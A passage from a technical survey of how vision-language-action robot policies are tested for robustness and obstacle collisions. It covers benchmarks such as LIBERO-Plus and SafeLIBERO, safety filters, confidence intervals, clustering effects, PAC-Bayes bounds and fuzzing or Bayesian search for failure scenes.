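A model can also score well overall but poorly on scenes where the layout changes. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% overall, higher than every system it compares, but only 58.4% on those scenes. In 2025, OpenVLA-OFT scored 74.2% on them, despite scoring only 69.6% overall. Layout changes are the part of the benchmark closest to an obstacle test, but they make up only 1,525 of its 10,030 scenes, so a model's overall score can rise even if it gets worse at them.

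LIBERO-Plus scores are also lower than they would be on a random sample of scenes. Fei and colleagues generated 14,000 candidates, removed those that all or most of their models solved, and then balanced the rest. If OpenVLA-OFT had solved every scene they removed, it would have scored about 78% instead of 69.6%. The filtering makes good policies easier to tell apart, but it means the score doesn't estimate how often a policy fails in ordinary use.

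### Changing one factor or several

When a policy fails in a scene with a new mug, a new lamp and a new camera angle, the tester can't tell which of them caused the failure. A one-factor test changes only one entry in the list. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) defends LIBERO-PRO's separate scores on these grounds, since they show whether a policy can handle new appearances, wording, positions or tasks. The table gives some of Fei and colleagues' one-factor success rates, in per cent, from before the filtering.

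| Policy | No change | Camera | Starting pose | Instruction | Lighting | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

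Reading along a row, a tester can say that the new camera positions lowered π0's score from 94.2% to 15.8%. It is less safe to conclude that cameras matter more than lighting in general, because that depends on how far the tester moved the camera and how much they changed the light, which have no common scale. *RoboSeed* gives the same warning about its own per-factor scores, because the categories differ in difficulty.

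One-factor tests miss interactions. A policy might manage with a dim lamp, and with a dark mug, but not with a dark mug under a dim lamp. To measure this for two changes, let $s_{00}$ be the success rate with neither, $s_{10}$ and $s_{01}$ the rates with one of them, and $s_{11}$ the rate with both. Fei and colleagues define a "compositionality gap", which simplifies to

$$\Delta = \frac{s_{11}\,s_{00} - s_{10}\,s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}.$$

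The gap is zero when each change cuts success by the same proportion whether or not the other is present. Suppose success is 95% normally, 60% with the dark mug and 80% with the dim lamp. With no interaction, success with both would be $0.60 \times 0.80 / 0.95$, or about 51%. If the tester measures 40%, then $\Delta \approx -0.013$, and the two changes together lower success more than expected from their separate effects.

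Fei and colleagues tested six kinds of change, running OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times for each single change and each pair, and found that the gap was consistently negative. Jin and colleagues, however, cite a real-robot study by Xie and colleagues in which most pairs of factors did not compound. Differences in the policies and robots may fully explain the disagreement. The choice of scale can matter too. If success with both changes were 48%, the gap would still be negative, but the total loss of 47 percentage points would be smaller than the sum of the two separate losses (35 and 15). A tester who reports an interaction should say which of these definitions they used.

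Joint tests and one-factor tests work well together. The joint test comes closer to real conditions, where several things differ from the training data at once, and the one-factor tests help to explain a bad result. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since seven factors with five settings each would give 78,125 scenes before any repeats.

### Which randomised factors help on a real arm

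Jin and colleagues compared training settings that differed in one kind of randomisation at a time, to find out which kinds help on a real robot. They trained OpenVLA-OFT entirely in simulation on five tasks for a two-armed robot, with 100 demonstrations per task for each setting. They ran the policies on a real robot with no further training, in more than 10,000 trials overall. The real tests varied the table covering, lighting, objects, positions and number of distractors. The rates below are averages over the five tasks.

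| Randomised in training | Success in unfamiliar simulated scenes | Success on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.4% | 7.2% |
| Distractor objects | 21.8% | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 26.0% | 12.9% |
| Background | 27.4% | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 32.6% | 20.8% |
| Table height | 38.6% | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera and background | 46.2% | 34.2% |
| All five | 52.8% | 37.8% |

Varying table height and camera position helped most. Jin and colleagues suggest that varying the geometry strengthens the link between what the policy sees and how it moves. That fits the LIBERO-PRO results, because a policy can't replay one fixed path if the table keeps changing height. Varying appearance helped less on its own but gave some further benefit when combined with the spatial changes.

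The averages above come from drawing each factor once per rollout. When Jin and colleagues instead redrew the camera position at every simulation step, real-world success rose by another 2.7 to 8.4 percentage points, depending on the task. Redrawing the background added 1.9 to 12.9 points, and redrawing the lighting added at most 2.3. They kept the table height and the distractors fixed during each rollout because changing them partway through could have made the task impossible.

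Randomised scenes also helped when the policy learned by trial and error. A modified OpenVLA-OFT trained only to copy demonstrations averaged 5.6% on the real robot. Trial-and-error training in simulation raised this to 33.4% without randomised scenes and 42.8% with them.

Obstacles may still be worth randomising even though distractors come last in the table. The study measures success and does not count contacts. Its simulated distractors were placed away from the objects the task needed, so training may seldom have required the arm to go around anything. A developer who wants the arm to avoid a mug would need demonstrations of it doing so.

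### Placing the obstacle and checking the scene

If the tester drops a mug at a random spot on a large table, the arm will usually pass nowhere near it. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, found that objects in the original LIBERO scenes rarely collide with the arm, which makes those scenes nearly useless for testing avoidance. The obstacle has to go where it matters. In the carrot test, with the carrot at $c$ and the bowl at $b$, the tester could place the mug at

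$$m = c + s\,(b - c) + d\,n,$$

where $n$ is a direction at right angles to the line from carrot to bowl. The number $s$ sets how far along the line the mug stands, and $d$ sets how far to the side. Taking $s = 0.5$ and $d = 0$ blocks the middle of the direct route. Drawing $s$ between 0.3 and 0.7, and $d$ within 5 cm either way, gives many different obstructions, including some that leave a narrow gap. A search program could instead hunt for the worst positions, which answers a different question from how often the arm collides.

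Each generated scene then has to pass some checks. No objects may overlap at the start, or the physics engine will throw them apart and the software may log a collision before the policy has acted. In Zhu and colleagues' automated system for tabletops, a language model proposes coordinates based on the sizes of the objects and the table, and the system validates them before loading the objects. Every object rests at the same height, so the problem is only two-dimensional. A cautious version of the check draws a circle around each object's base and requires the distance between any two centres to exceed the sum of the two radii. The arm's starting pose must also be checked for overlaps.

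**The task must still be possible.** Zhou, Xu and colleagues limit how far each property may move from its original value, and they don't combine a new goal with other changes, because some combinations would be infeasible. The instruction must also remain true. If it mentions "the black bowl next to the cookie box", Fei and colleagues keep that bowl next to that box when they move things. They also sort their scenes by how many of four policies solved them, and the hardest level contains the scenes that none solved. We can't tell from the policies' failures alone whether such a scene is very hard or impossible.

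An obstacle test also needs **a safe path**, meaning at least one way to finish the task without touching the mug. The most convincing evidence that one exists is a recorded run that follows it. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a simulated benchmark for safe manipulation, generates collision-free demonstrations in its scenes, although part of the process still needs a person. A motion-planning program can also search for a path, as long as it accounts for the forearm and the carried carrot as well as the gripper. If 10 scenes out of 100 have no safe path, even a perfect policy can't exceed a 90% safe-success rate. A tester might keep a few such scenes to see whether the robot stops, but should score them separately.

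Rejecting bad scenes also makes the test easier on average than the tester specified, because crowded tables fail the checks more often than empty ones. The tester should report how many scenes the checks removed and why.

### SafeLIBERO and its moving obstacles

SafeLIBERO, a benchmark by Hu and colleagues, adds everyday objects as obstacles to 16 LIBERO tasks, such as "Put the bowl on top of the cabinet". The obstacle stands near the target object at Level I and directly in the arm's path at Level II. Each task has 50 rollouts per level with randomised object positions, for 1,600 in total. A collision doesn't end the rollout, so the same rollout can count as both a success and a collision.

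Hu and colleagues used it to test a safety filter, a program that corrects the policy's commands before they reach the arm. A vision-language model looks at the scene and names the single most dangerous obstacle. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth readings locate it in space. The filter then encloses the obstacle and the gripper in ellipsoids, calculates the distance $h$ between them, and picks the command closest to the policy's own that satisfies

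$$\dot{h} \ge -10\,h,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which the distance changes. With $h$ in metres, a gripper 5 cm from the mug may approach at no more than 0.5 m/s. At 1 cm the limit is 0.1 m/s, and at zero distance the gripper may not move closer at all.

The next table gives their results for π0.5 without and with the filter, with collision rates calculated from the share of collision-free rollouts.

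| Task group | Collision rate, no filter | Collision rate, filter | Success rate, no filter | Success rate, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 86.0% | 32.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 80.0% | 23.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 82.0% | 28.7% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 83.5% | 40.2% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The unfiltered policy finished more than half of its tasks but touched the obstacle in over four-fifths of its rollouts. So a policy can appear robust to added objects, as π0 did in LIBERO-Plus, and still run into them. OpenVLA-OFT without a filter was worse, with collisions in about 89% of rollouts. (That is the mean of its four groups. The average printed in the paper implies 94%, which doesn't match its own rows.)

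The filter also raised success in three of the four groups, partly because an obstacle that the arm knocks over can hide the target. Success fell in the Long group, which contains multi-step tasks. Hu and colleagues observe that the filter can push the arm into positions that were rare in training, such as unusual heights, and the policy may not recover.

Hu and colleagues report success and collision avoidance separately, so the filter's average safe-success rate could be anywhere from 36.4% to 65.5%. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report this rate directly and add a third level, in which the obstacle moves in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They made the obstacle slower than the arm so that a competent filter should be able to handle it.

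They compare two filters on π0.5. The fixed filter receives the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updates it. The updating filter tracks every object from camera images at each step. It uses the policy's internal attention values to identify the object the arm is reaching for, such as a carrot, and does not treat that object as an obstacle. The figures below are averages over their four task groups.

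| Obstacle | Filter | Success rate | Collision rate | Safe-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the target | None | 55.0% | 87.6% | 11.5% |
| | Fixed | 73.0% | 17.8% | 63.1% |
| | Updating | 67.5% | 23.6% | 59.9% |
| In the arm's path | None | 57.8% | 77.0% | 20.0% |
| | Fixed | 67.8% | 23.9% | 55.6% |
| | Updating | 71.1% | 31.3% | 53.8% |
| Moving | None | 69.4% | 76.3% | 21.4% |
| | Fixed | 63.5% | 70.8% | 25.5% |
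| | Updating | 69.1% | 26.9% | 55.8% |

On the two static levels, the unfiltered policy's average collision rate is 82.3%, close to the 82.9% that Hu and colleagues measured, so the baseline seems dependable. With moving obstacles, the fixed filter is almost useless because it still uses a position the obstacle has left. The updating filter's collision rate is about 44 percentage points lower. Its success rate is 69.1%, no better than the 69.4% without a filter, so a benchmark that reported only success would have missed the improvement.

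None of these filters comes close to eliminating collisions. Both papers' filters protect only the gripper, so the elbow or forearm can still hit something, and errors in locating the obstacle cause more collisions. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) applies its safety limits while the policy is generating actions, and reports avoiding collisions in 82.81% of SafeLIBERO rollouts, with a success rate of 81.62%.

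A filter also makes "unseen" ambiguous, because an obstacle may be new to the policy but not to the filter. Hu and colleagues prompt their vision-language model to choose the obstacle's name from a prepared list where possible, and Park and colleagues trained their detector to pick out the movable objects in these scenes. The fixed filter avoids this problem because it gets the obstacle's position from the simulator, but no real robot has that information. To test a filtered robot against unseen obstacles, the tester needs objects that are missing from the policy's training data, the detector's training data and the list of names.

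## How many test scenes are needed, and what they cover

Suppose a tester draws 100 random scenes, runs the policy once in each, and the arm never touches the mug. The true collision rate, over all the scenes the tester might have drawn, could still be 2%. A policy with that rate gets through 100 random scenes without a collision about 13% of the time. A finite test can only narrow down the true rate, and how far depends on the number of scenes and how much they differ.

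### Confidence intervals for success and collision rates

If a policy succeeds with probability $p$, the number of successes $k$ in $n$ independent rollouts follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson method uses this distribution to find the values of $p$ that fit the result. For a 95% interval, the lower end $p_L$ is the rate at which $k$ or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time. The upper end $p_U$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

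$$\sum_{j=k}^{n}\binom{n}{j}p_L^{\,j}(1-p_L)^{n-j}=0.025, \qquad \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p_U^{\,j}(1-p_U)^{n-j}=0.025.$$

Statisticians call the method exact because its intervals contain the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests, however small $n$ is. In NVIDIA's example, a policy succeeds in 90% of its rollouts. The interval is 80.5% to 95.9% after 70 rollouts and 88.0% to 91.8% after 1,030, so about 15 times as many rollouts make it only four times narrower. The method also works for collision rates. In the invented carrot test, the arm touched the mug in 25 of 100 rollouts, which gives an interval of about 17% to 35%.

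Comparing two policies takes more rollouts than many testers run. For an 80% chance of telling a 60% success rate from a 70% one at the usual 5% significance level, testers need about 356 independent trials per policy, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). *PhAIL* (2026) reviewed 13 papers from 2023 to 2025 that tested VLAs on real robots. These papers typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition, and none reported confidence intervals. Even ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate of 72%, according to the intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026).

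Small samples are especially misleading when a developer tests many versions of a policy and keeps the best. *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop* (2026) describes an automated system that spent five days trying to improve a VLA called SmolVLA. One early version scored 63% over 100 episodes, and no later version beat it. When the system tested that version repeatedly, its success rate over 1,200 episodes was 56.5%, so the first score was partly luck. A developer who picks the policy with the lowest collision rate has the same problem, and should test the chosen policy again on fresh scenes.

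Stopping a test as soon as the results look good makes an ordinary confidence interval or significance test unreliable. *VLA Foundry* (2026), a software framework for training and testing VLAs, avoids this problem with a sequential method called STEP, which lets the tester check results as they arrive and decide whether to stop.

### What a run of zero collisions proves

When a policy has no collisions at all, the tester mainly wants an upper limit on the true rate. If the collision rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound:

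$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. If the collision rate were above $p_{\max}$, a test with no collisions would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 2,995 | 0.10% |

Showing that the collision rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes 2,995 runs without a collision. A test that allows one collision needs 4,742 runs, and the tester has to choose that test in advance. OpenVLA's hardware comparison required two and a half minutes of labour per run. At that pace, 2,995 real runs would take about 125 hours for one policy.

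In *CORE-RL* (2026), a developer deploys a policy only if the upper bound on its failure rate is below a chosen threshold. Statistics can't determine that threshold, because it depends on how the robot will be used. A collision rate of 1 in 1,000 may be fine for an arm that moves plastic mugs a few times a day, but a robot that makes 1,000 trips a day would average one collision a day. For very low thresholds, testers can use importance sampling, which draws dangerous scenes more often and then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for this.

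### Why new scenes are worth more than repeats

The formulas above assume independent runs, but ten runs in the same scene are not independent. For example, the arm may hit a mug in its path in all ten runs, or miss a distant mug in all ten. The within-scene correlation $\rho$ measures this dependence as the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between scenes. It equals 1 if every run in a scene ends the same way, and 0 if the choice of scene makes no difference.

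With $n$ rollouts in total and $m$ in each scene, the effective number of independent rollouts is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the denominator, known as the design effect, to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on surveys. For 100 scenes with 10 runs each and $\rho = 0.5$, the 1,000 rollouts are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. Running the policy once in each of 1,000 scenes would give 1,000 independent rollouts. Repeated runs help show whether a particular failure is consistent, but they are an inefficient way to estimate an average rate.

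A dataset's effective sample size depends on what is being estimated. In an example from *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), 1,000 clustered observations were equivalent to about 217 independent ones for estimating the median, but about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. A robot test may likewise have different values of $\rho$ for success and collisions, so the tester should calculate each separately. According to the same paper, the formula describes the variance approximately and can't simply replace $n$ in an exact guarantee.

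This is a problem when a test has no collisions, because $\rho$ can't be estimated without them. The tester can still get a safe bound by counting scenes instead of runs. If 100 random scenes each have 10 runs without a collision, the bound for 100 collision-free trials applies to the share of scenes with at least one collision in 10 runs. That share is below 3.0%, and the collision rate per run can't be higher than that share. Treating all 1,000 runs as independent would have given a bound of 0.3%, which is too low unless the collision rate is the same in every scene.

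Clustering also has a large effect in practice. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested VLAs on LIBERO tasks after altering the robot's own setup, for instance by moving a camera. At the middle severity, eight models averaged 76.7% success over 168,000 rollouts. If the rollouts were independent, the 95% interval would be 76.5% to 76.9%. But they came from only 40 tasks, some much harder than others. Cui and colleagues resampled whole tasks instead of single rollouts and got an interval of 74.2% to 78.9%, about 12 times wider. Roughly 1,200 independent rollouts would give the same precision. Because each task contributed 4,200 rollouts, a within-task correlation of about 0.03 is enough to explain this loss of precision.

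When testing unseen obstacles, testers should count the distinct obstacles as well as the scenes. Suppose the arm avoids 20 randomly chosen mugs in 50 scenes each. That makes 1,000 rollouts without a collision, but if a mug's shape determines whether the policy detects it, the test has only 20 independent results. The upper bound on the share of mugs the policy would hit is then 13.9%, and adding scenes with the same 20 mugs won't lower it.

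### Covering combinations of factors

Random sampling estimates how often a policy fails, but it can miss particular combinations of conditions, such as a dark mug under a dim lamp. With eight factors of five values each, testing every combination would take $5^8 = 390{,}625$ scenes.

Software testers often cover every pair of values rather than every full combination. The eight factors form 28 pairs, each with 25 possible pairs of values, for 700 value pairs in total. Each scene covers 28 of these, so a few dozen well-chosen scenes can cover all 700. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) calls such a set of scenes a covering array and lists several programs that generate them, including ACTS and PICT. The table shows a small array for three factors with two values each, which needs four scenes instead of the eight required to cover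 every combination.

| Scene | Mug | Lamp | Mug's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light | Bright | Left |
| 2 | Light | Dim | Right |
| 3 | Dark | Bright | Right |
| 4 | Dark | Dim | Left |

Pairwise coverage can miss any failure that depends on three or more factors. For example, four scenes can cover every pair of values for mug color (dark or light), mug position (left or right) and lamp brightness (dim or bright), but still miss a collision that happens only with a dark mug on the right under a dim lamp. With eight factors of five values each, there are 7,000 three-way combinations, and a pairwise set of 36 scenes covers at most 2,016 of them. Each pair may also appear only once, so a collision that happens in a fifth of runs with that pair will probably not show up. If the mug is tested at only five positions, the positions between them remain untested.

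The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides a scene into factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. If the mug's shape and colour are separate factors, a pairwise set can leave out some combinations of shape, colour and position. If the 25 mugs are instead values of a single factor, the set must include every mug in all five positions, which takes at least 125 scenes.

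*OGAM* (Darwish, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applied pairwise testing to the instructions given to four VLAs. Combining actions and objects from one LIBERO kitchen scene gave 234 possible instructions, which pairwise coverage reduced to 90. Three of these were already in the benchmark and were removed. Of the remaining 87, 24 described something the robot could sensibly do. None of the four policies completed any of the 24, although they completed 48% to 92% of the original tasks when the instructions were reworded. This is strong evidence that the policies could not handle new requests, but weak evidence for pairwise testing in particular, since almost any sample of new instructions would have exposed the same failure. Darwish and colleagues kept the objects in fixed positions, but note that a tester could add position and orientation as factors.

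A tester can't estimate a collision rate from a covering array, because its scenes include every pair regardless of how common each pair is. The tester can run the array first to look for failures, then a random sample to estimate the rate. *FATE-VLA* (2026) instead measures coverage by how much of the table the target object's starting positions have covered. That would reveal an untested corner of the table, but not an untested combination of corner and lighting.

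### How RoboLab and other benchmarks choose tasks and rollouts

RoboLab has 120 pick-and-place tasks, all designed by hand. Each task has a written instruction and a set of objects arranged on a table, chosen from a library of about 300. Each is also tagged with the abilities it needs, which can be visual (such as recognising a colour), relational (such as counting) or procedural (such as stacking). Testers can use the tags to see how well the benchmark covers each ability. For instance, only six tasks involve stacking.

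RoboLab can also generate scenes automatically. A language model receives a theme such as "messy counter" and proposes a layout, and a geometry program then moves overlapping objects apart. The physics engine simulates the scene for 300 steps. If an object shifts by more than about 2 cm, the language model receives an error message and revises the layout.

*RoboLab* compares five policies for the same type of robot, running each one ten times per task, or 1,200 times in total. π0.5 succeeded most often (28.0%), followed by π0-FAST (15.5%), GR00T N1.6 (7.2%), π0 (5.0%) and PaliGemma (3.4%). The main results also include partial credit, smoothness and speed, but not collision rates, even though the software logs gripper collisions.

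*RoboLab* warns that ten rollouts of a single task give an interval of about ±30 percentage points around the success rate when that rate is near 50%. It recommends at least 100 rollouts per task for conclusions about individual tasks or for differences smaller than 10 points. The calculation in *Physical AI* suggests that even 100 is too few to tell two policies apart on one task, since detecting a 10-point difference took 356 rollouts. Averages over all 120 tasks are much more precise.

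*VoLo* (2026) runs three rollouts on each of 126 tasks built on RoboLab, and starts every system's rollouts from identical scenes so that it can compare them in pairs. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) draws 1,506 scenes, 15% of those in LIBERO-Plus, and runs each once. As an illustration, the last column below applies the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ with an assumed within-task correlation of 0.1.

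| Test | Underlying tasks | Rollouts per task | Total rollouts | Effective number if $\rho = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, all four groups | 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 339 |
| LIBERO-Plus, 15% sample | 40 | about 38 | 1,506 | 323 |
| SafeLIBERO, both levels | 16 | 100 | 1,600 | 147 |
| RoboLab | 120 | 10 | 1,200 | 632 |
| *VoLo* | 126 | 3 | 378 | 315 |

With this correlation, 378 rollouts in *VoLo* provide almost as much information about new tasks as 2,000 in LIBERO. SafeLIBERO, the only one of the five designed around obstacles, has the smallest effective number because it has only 16 tasks. These figures matter if the tester wants to generalise to other tasks. A factory that needs a robot for exactly those 16 tasks can treat them as fixed, in which case repeating each task provides more information.

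The 2.2-point gap between GR00T N1.6 and π0 on RoboLab would be statistically significant with 1,200 independent rollouts per policy, but not with 632. The gap between π0.5 and π0-FAST is large enough to be significant with either number.

RoboLab tests individual scene factors more narrowly, using only two simple tasks with a banana and a bowl. π0.5 succeeded in 95% of trials when the objects moved within a 10 cm or 20 cm range, but in 62.5% when the range was 30 cm. Moving the wrist camera lowered its success rate to 60%. Two tasks are too few to show how well these results apply to a crowded table.

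### What more sampling can't show

All of these intervals apply only to the distribution of scenes that the tester sampled. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), which combines a few real trials with many simulated ones, makes this explicit by defining the quantity it estimates as an average over a stated distribution of environments. If the real environments differ from that distribution, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct for the difference.

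Objects missing from the simulator's library are a clear example, because their probability of appearing in a test is zero. RoboLab focuses on rigid objects, so a tester who samples its library could run a million scenes without the arm ever meeting a loose cable. Let $w$ be the share of real scenes whose obstacle is missing from the library. The real collision rate is then

$$p_{\text{real}} = (1-w)\,p_{\text{library}} + w\,p_{\text{missing}},$$

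even if the simulator is perfect in every other way. Suppose 2,995 clean rollouts have shown that $p_{\text{library}}$ is below 0.1%. If 2% of real scenes contain a missing kind of obstacle and the robot hits half of those, its real collision rate is at least 1%, ten times the bound. More simulated rollouts can reduce the uncertainty about $p_{\text{library}}$, but they provide no information about $w$ or $p_{\text{missing}}$.

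Holding a factor fixed causes the same problem, because its other values are never sampled. Cui and colleagues built *LIBERO-RIG* to test changes to the robot that earlier benchmarks mostly left out, such as a miscalibrated camera or a controller running at the wrong speed. At the highest severity, average success fell from 93.2% to 50.9%. They also compared OpenVLA-OFT with the version that Fei and colleagues had trained on varied scenes. The extra training raised success from 59.0% to 78.7% when the main camera moved, but didn't help when the arm's commands were slightly rotated (67.3% without the training and 66.3% with it). A benchmark that varied only the main camera would have made the trained version look robust.

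### Mathematical bounds for new environments

Some researchers try to guarantee a policy's performance in new environments from its results in the training environments, without a separate test. Most of this work uses PAC-Bayes theory (short for "probably approximately correct" and Bayesian). The developer fixes a probability distribution $P_0$ over policies before training and ends up with another, $P$, afterwards. If $\hat{C}$ is the average collision rate over $N$ independent training environments, a standard bound on the rate $C$ in new environments from the same source is

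$$C \le \hat{C} + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}},$$

which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. The term $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)$ measures how far training has moved the distribution, and it acts as a penalty for fitting the training environments too closely. With 1,000 environments, a KL term of 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about 9 percentage points above the training rate. A clean test in 1,000 fresh scenes would give a much tighter bound of 0.3%, so this approach is most useful when fresh scenes are scarce.

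*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the basic theory requires independent data, but data from policies that learn by trial and error usually isn't independent, because each observation depends on the previous action. In *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues (2025) derived a bound that allows for this dependence and was tight enough to be informative on several simulated control tasks.

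*PAC-DP* (2026) applies the theory to diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In tests that included a real robot arm, policies trained with its bound succeeded more often than standard ones, especially with little training data. But the bound covers the error in removing noise, not the collision rate. A policy could imitate its demonstrations closely on average and still hit a mug because of a small error at a critical moment.

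*Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026) emphasises in its review of the theory that these guarantees depend on how the training data was produced. For example, if the training environments never contained a loose cable, the bound doesn't cover scenes with one.

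## Searching for scenes in which the policy fails

A random scene rarely causes a failure that requires several conditions at once. Suppose the arm hits the mug only if the mug stands close to the arm's path, its handle points towards the gripper, and the lamp is dim. If each condition holds in a tenth of scenes, independently of the others, all three hold in one scene out of 1,000. A tester who draws 500 random scenes has about a 61% chance of missing this arrangement. A search uses the results of earlier rollouts to choose the next scene and can often find such an arrangement in far fewer runs.

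### Measuring how close the arm came

A yes-or-no collision record gives a search very little to work with. If the arm passes the mug at 20 cm, 8 cm and 1 cm in three rollouts, the record shows three clean runs, although the third scene is obviously the one to explore further. The tester can instead record a safety margin, such as the smallest distance between arm and obstacle during the rollout:

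$$m(\xi) = \min_t \; \mathrm{dist}(A_t, O_t).$$

Here $A_t$ is the space that the arm and anything it carries fill at time $t$, and $O_t$ is the space that the obstacle fills. The search minimizes the margin over the scenes $\xi$ that the tester allows, and a margin of zero means contact. Without the usual checks for overlaps, the easiest way to reach zero is to start the rollout with a mug inside the gripper, which is not a failure of the policy.

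This margin has two weaknesses. It is zero for both a light brush and a hard blow, so a tester who cares about damage needs to add the speed or force of the contact. It can also change abruptly. When the mug moves a centimetre, the policy may send the arm round the other side, and the margin changes from 1 cm to 10 cm.

### Random mutation

In software testing, fuzzing means running a program on many randomly generated or altered inputs. A simple guided version for robots starts from one scene, changes an entry or two at random, runs the policy, and keeps the new scene if the margin has shrunk. The simulator only has to load a scene, run it and return the margin, and the tester doesn't need to know how the policy works internally.

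The method gets stuck when every small change makes the margin larger but a very different scene would produce a collision. For example, the arm may clear a mug by at least 2 cm wherever the mug stands to the left of the bowl, but hit one on the right. Restarting from many scenes helps, as does keeping a population of candidates. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) uses a population to search for object shapes that make a policy fail. It bends a 3D model at chosen points, tests each shape from many starting positions in parallel, and makes more local changes in later rounds.

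*VLATest* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the largest fuzzing study of VLAs, doesn't use guidance. It generated 18,604 scenes at random, varying up to ten properties: the type, position and orientation of the target objects, those of the other objects on the table, the number of other objects, the brightness of the light, and the camera's position and angle. It ran seven policies from 2022 to 2024 for a total of 78,604 rollouts, which took more than 580 GPU hours.

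The policies did badly even under ordinary conditions. Average success was 12.8% at picking up an object, 6.0% at moving one object near another, and at most 1.2% on the two harder tasks. Adding four extra objects to the table reduced success at picking up an object from 17.3% to about 8%. When Wang and colleagues drew all the objects from a set of 56 missing from the policies' training data, average success at picking one up fell from 12.8% to 3.3%.

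When the 1,434 successful rollouts were repeated with one change to the scene, 61.3% succeeded again under altered lighting and 34.0% after the camera was moved by up to 5 cm and turned by up to 5°. Some of the failures may be due to chance, because a policy that varies from run to run would fail some repeats even in an unchanged scene.

Wang and colleagues expected the robot to avoid touching the extra objects, but they scored only grasping, moving and completing the task, so a policy could knock over a can and still pass. In the main test, they also kept objects at least 15 cm apart, which prevents overlaps but leaves out the crowded arrangements where a collision is most likely. They suggest guided search as a more efficient way to choose positions.

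### Bayesian optimisation and other learned predictions

Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the rollouts so far and uses it to choose the next scene. The usual model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar scenes have similar margins. For any untested scene it gives a predicted margin $\mu(\xi)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(\xi)$, and a common rule is to test the scene with the lowest value of

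$$\mu(\xi) - \kappa\,\sigma(\xi),$$

where $\kappa$ sets how much the search favours unexplored scenes. Take $\kappa = 2$ and two candidate positions for the mug. The first has a predicted margin of 3 cm with an uncertainty of 0.5 cm, and scores 2. The second has a predicted margin of 5 cm with an uncertainty of 3 cm, and scores −1. The search tries the second, because a collision there is still quite possible.

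The simulator again has to return only a margin, so the method suits slow simulators that allow few rollouts. But the scene must be described by a fairly short list of numbers, and the margin should change smoothly with them. The method works poorly with dozens of parameters, with an arm that suddenly switches sides, and with choices such as mug or kettle that have no values in between. It may also use most of its runs on similar scenes around one failure. *ROBOGATE* (2026) criticises an earlier Bayesian method for looking only for the worst case, and instead concentrates its samples along the boundary between success and failure. In the carrot test, that boundary would show how far a mug must be from the arm's path for the policy to succeed.

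*FATE-VLA* replaces the Gaussian process with a random forest, a set of decision trees that can handle object types as well as positions. It generates several candidate scenes, predicts each one's probability of failure $\hat{p}$, and measures its distance $d$ from the scenes already tested, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One version of the method then runs the candidate with the highest value of

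$$\alpha\,\hat{p} + (1-\alpha)\,d, \qquad \alpha = \min(0.85,\; i/N),$$

where $i$ is the number of the current scene and $N$ the total. Early on, the search mostly spreads out. Later it mostly pursues predicted failures, but it never stops exploring entirely. The experiment used SIMPLER's pick-up task with seven objects and 200 scenes per run, and repeated every run ten times. The table gives the percentage of scenes in which each policy failed.

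| Policy | Random scenes | Scenes spread out, no prediction | Best version with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 65.3 |
| EO-1 | 36.7 | 38.0 | 60.0 |
| π0 | 54.0 | 55.5 | 73.7 |
| OpenVLA | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.5 |

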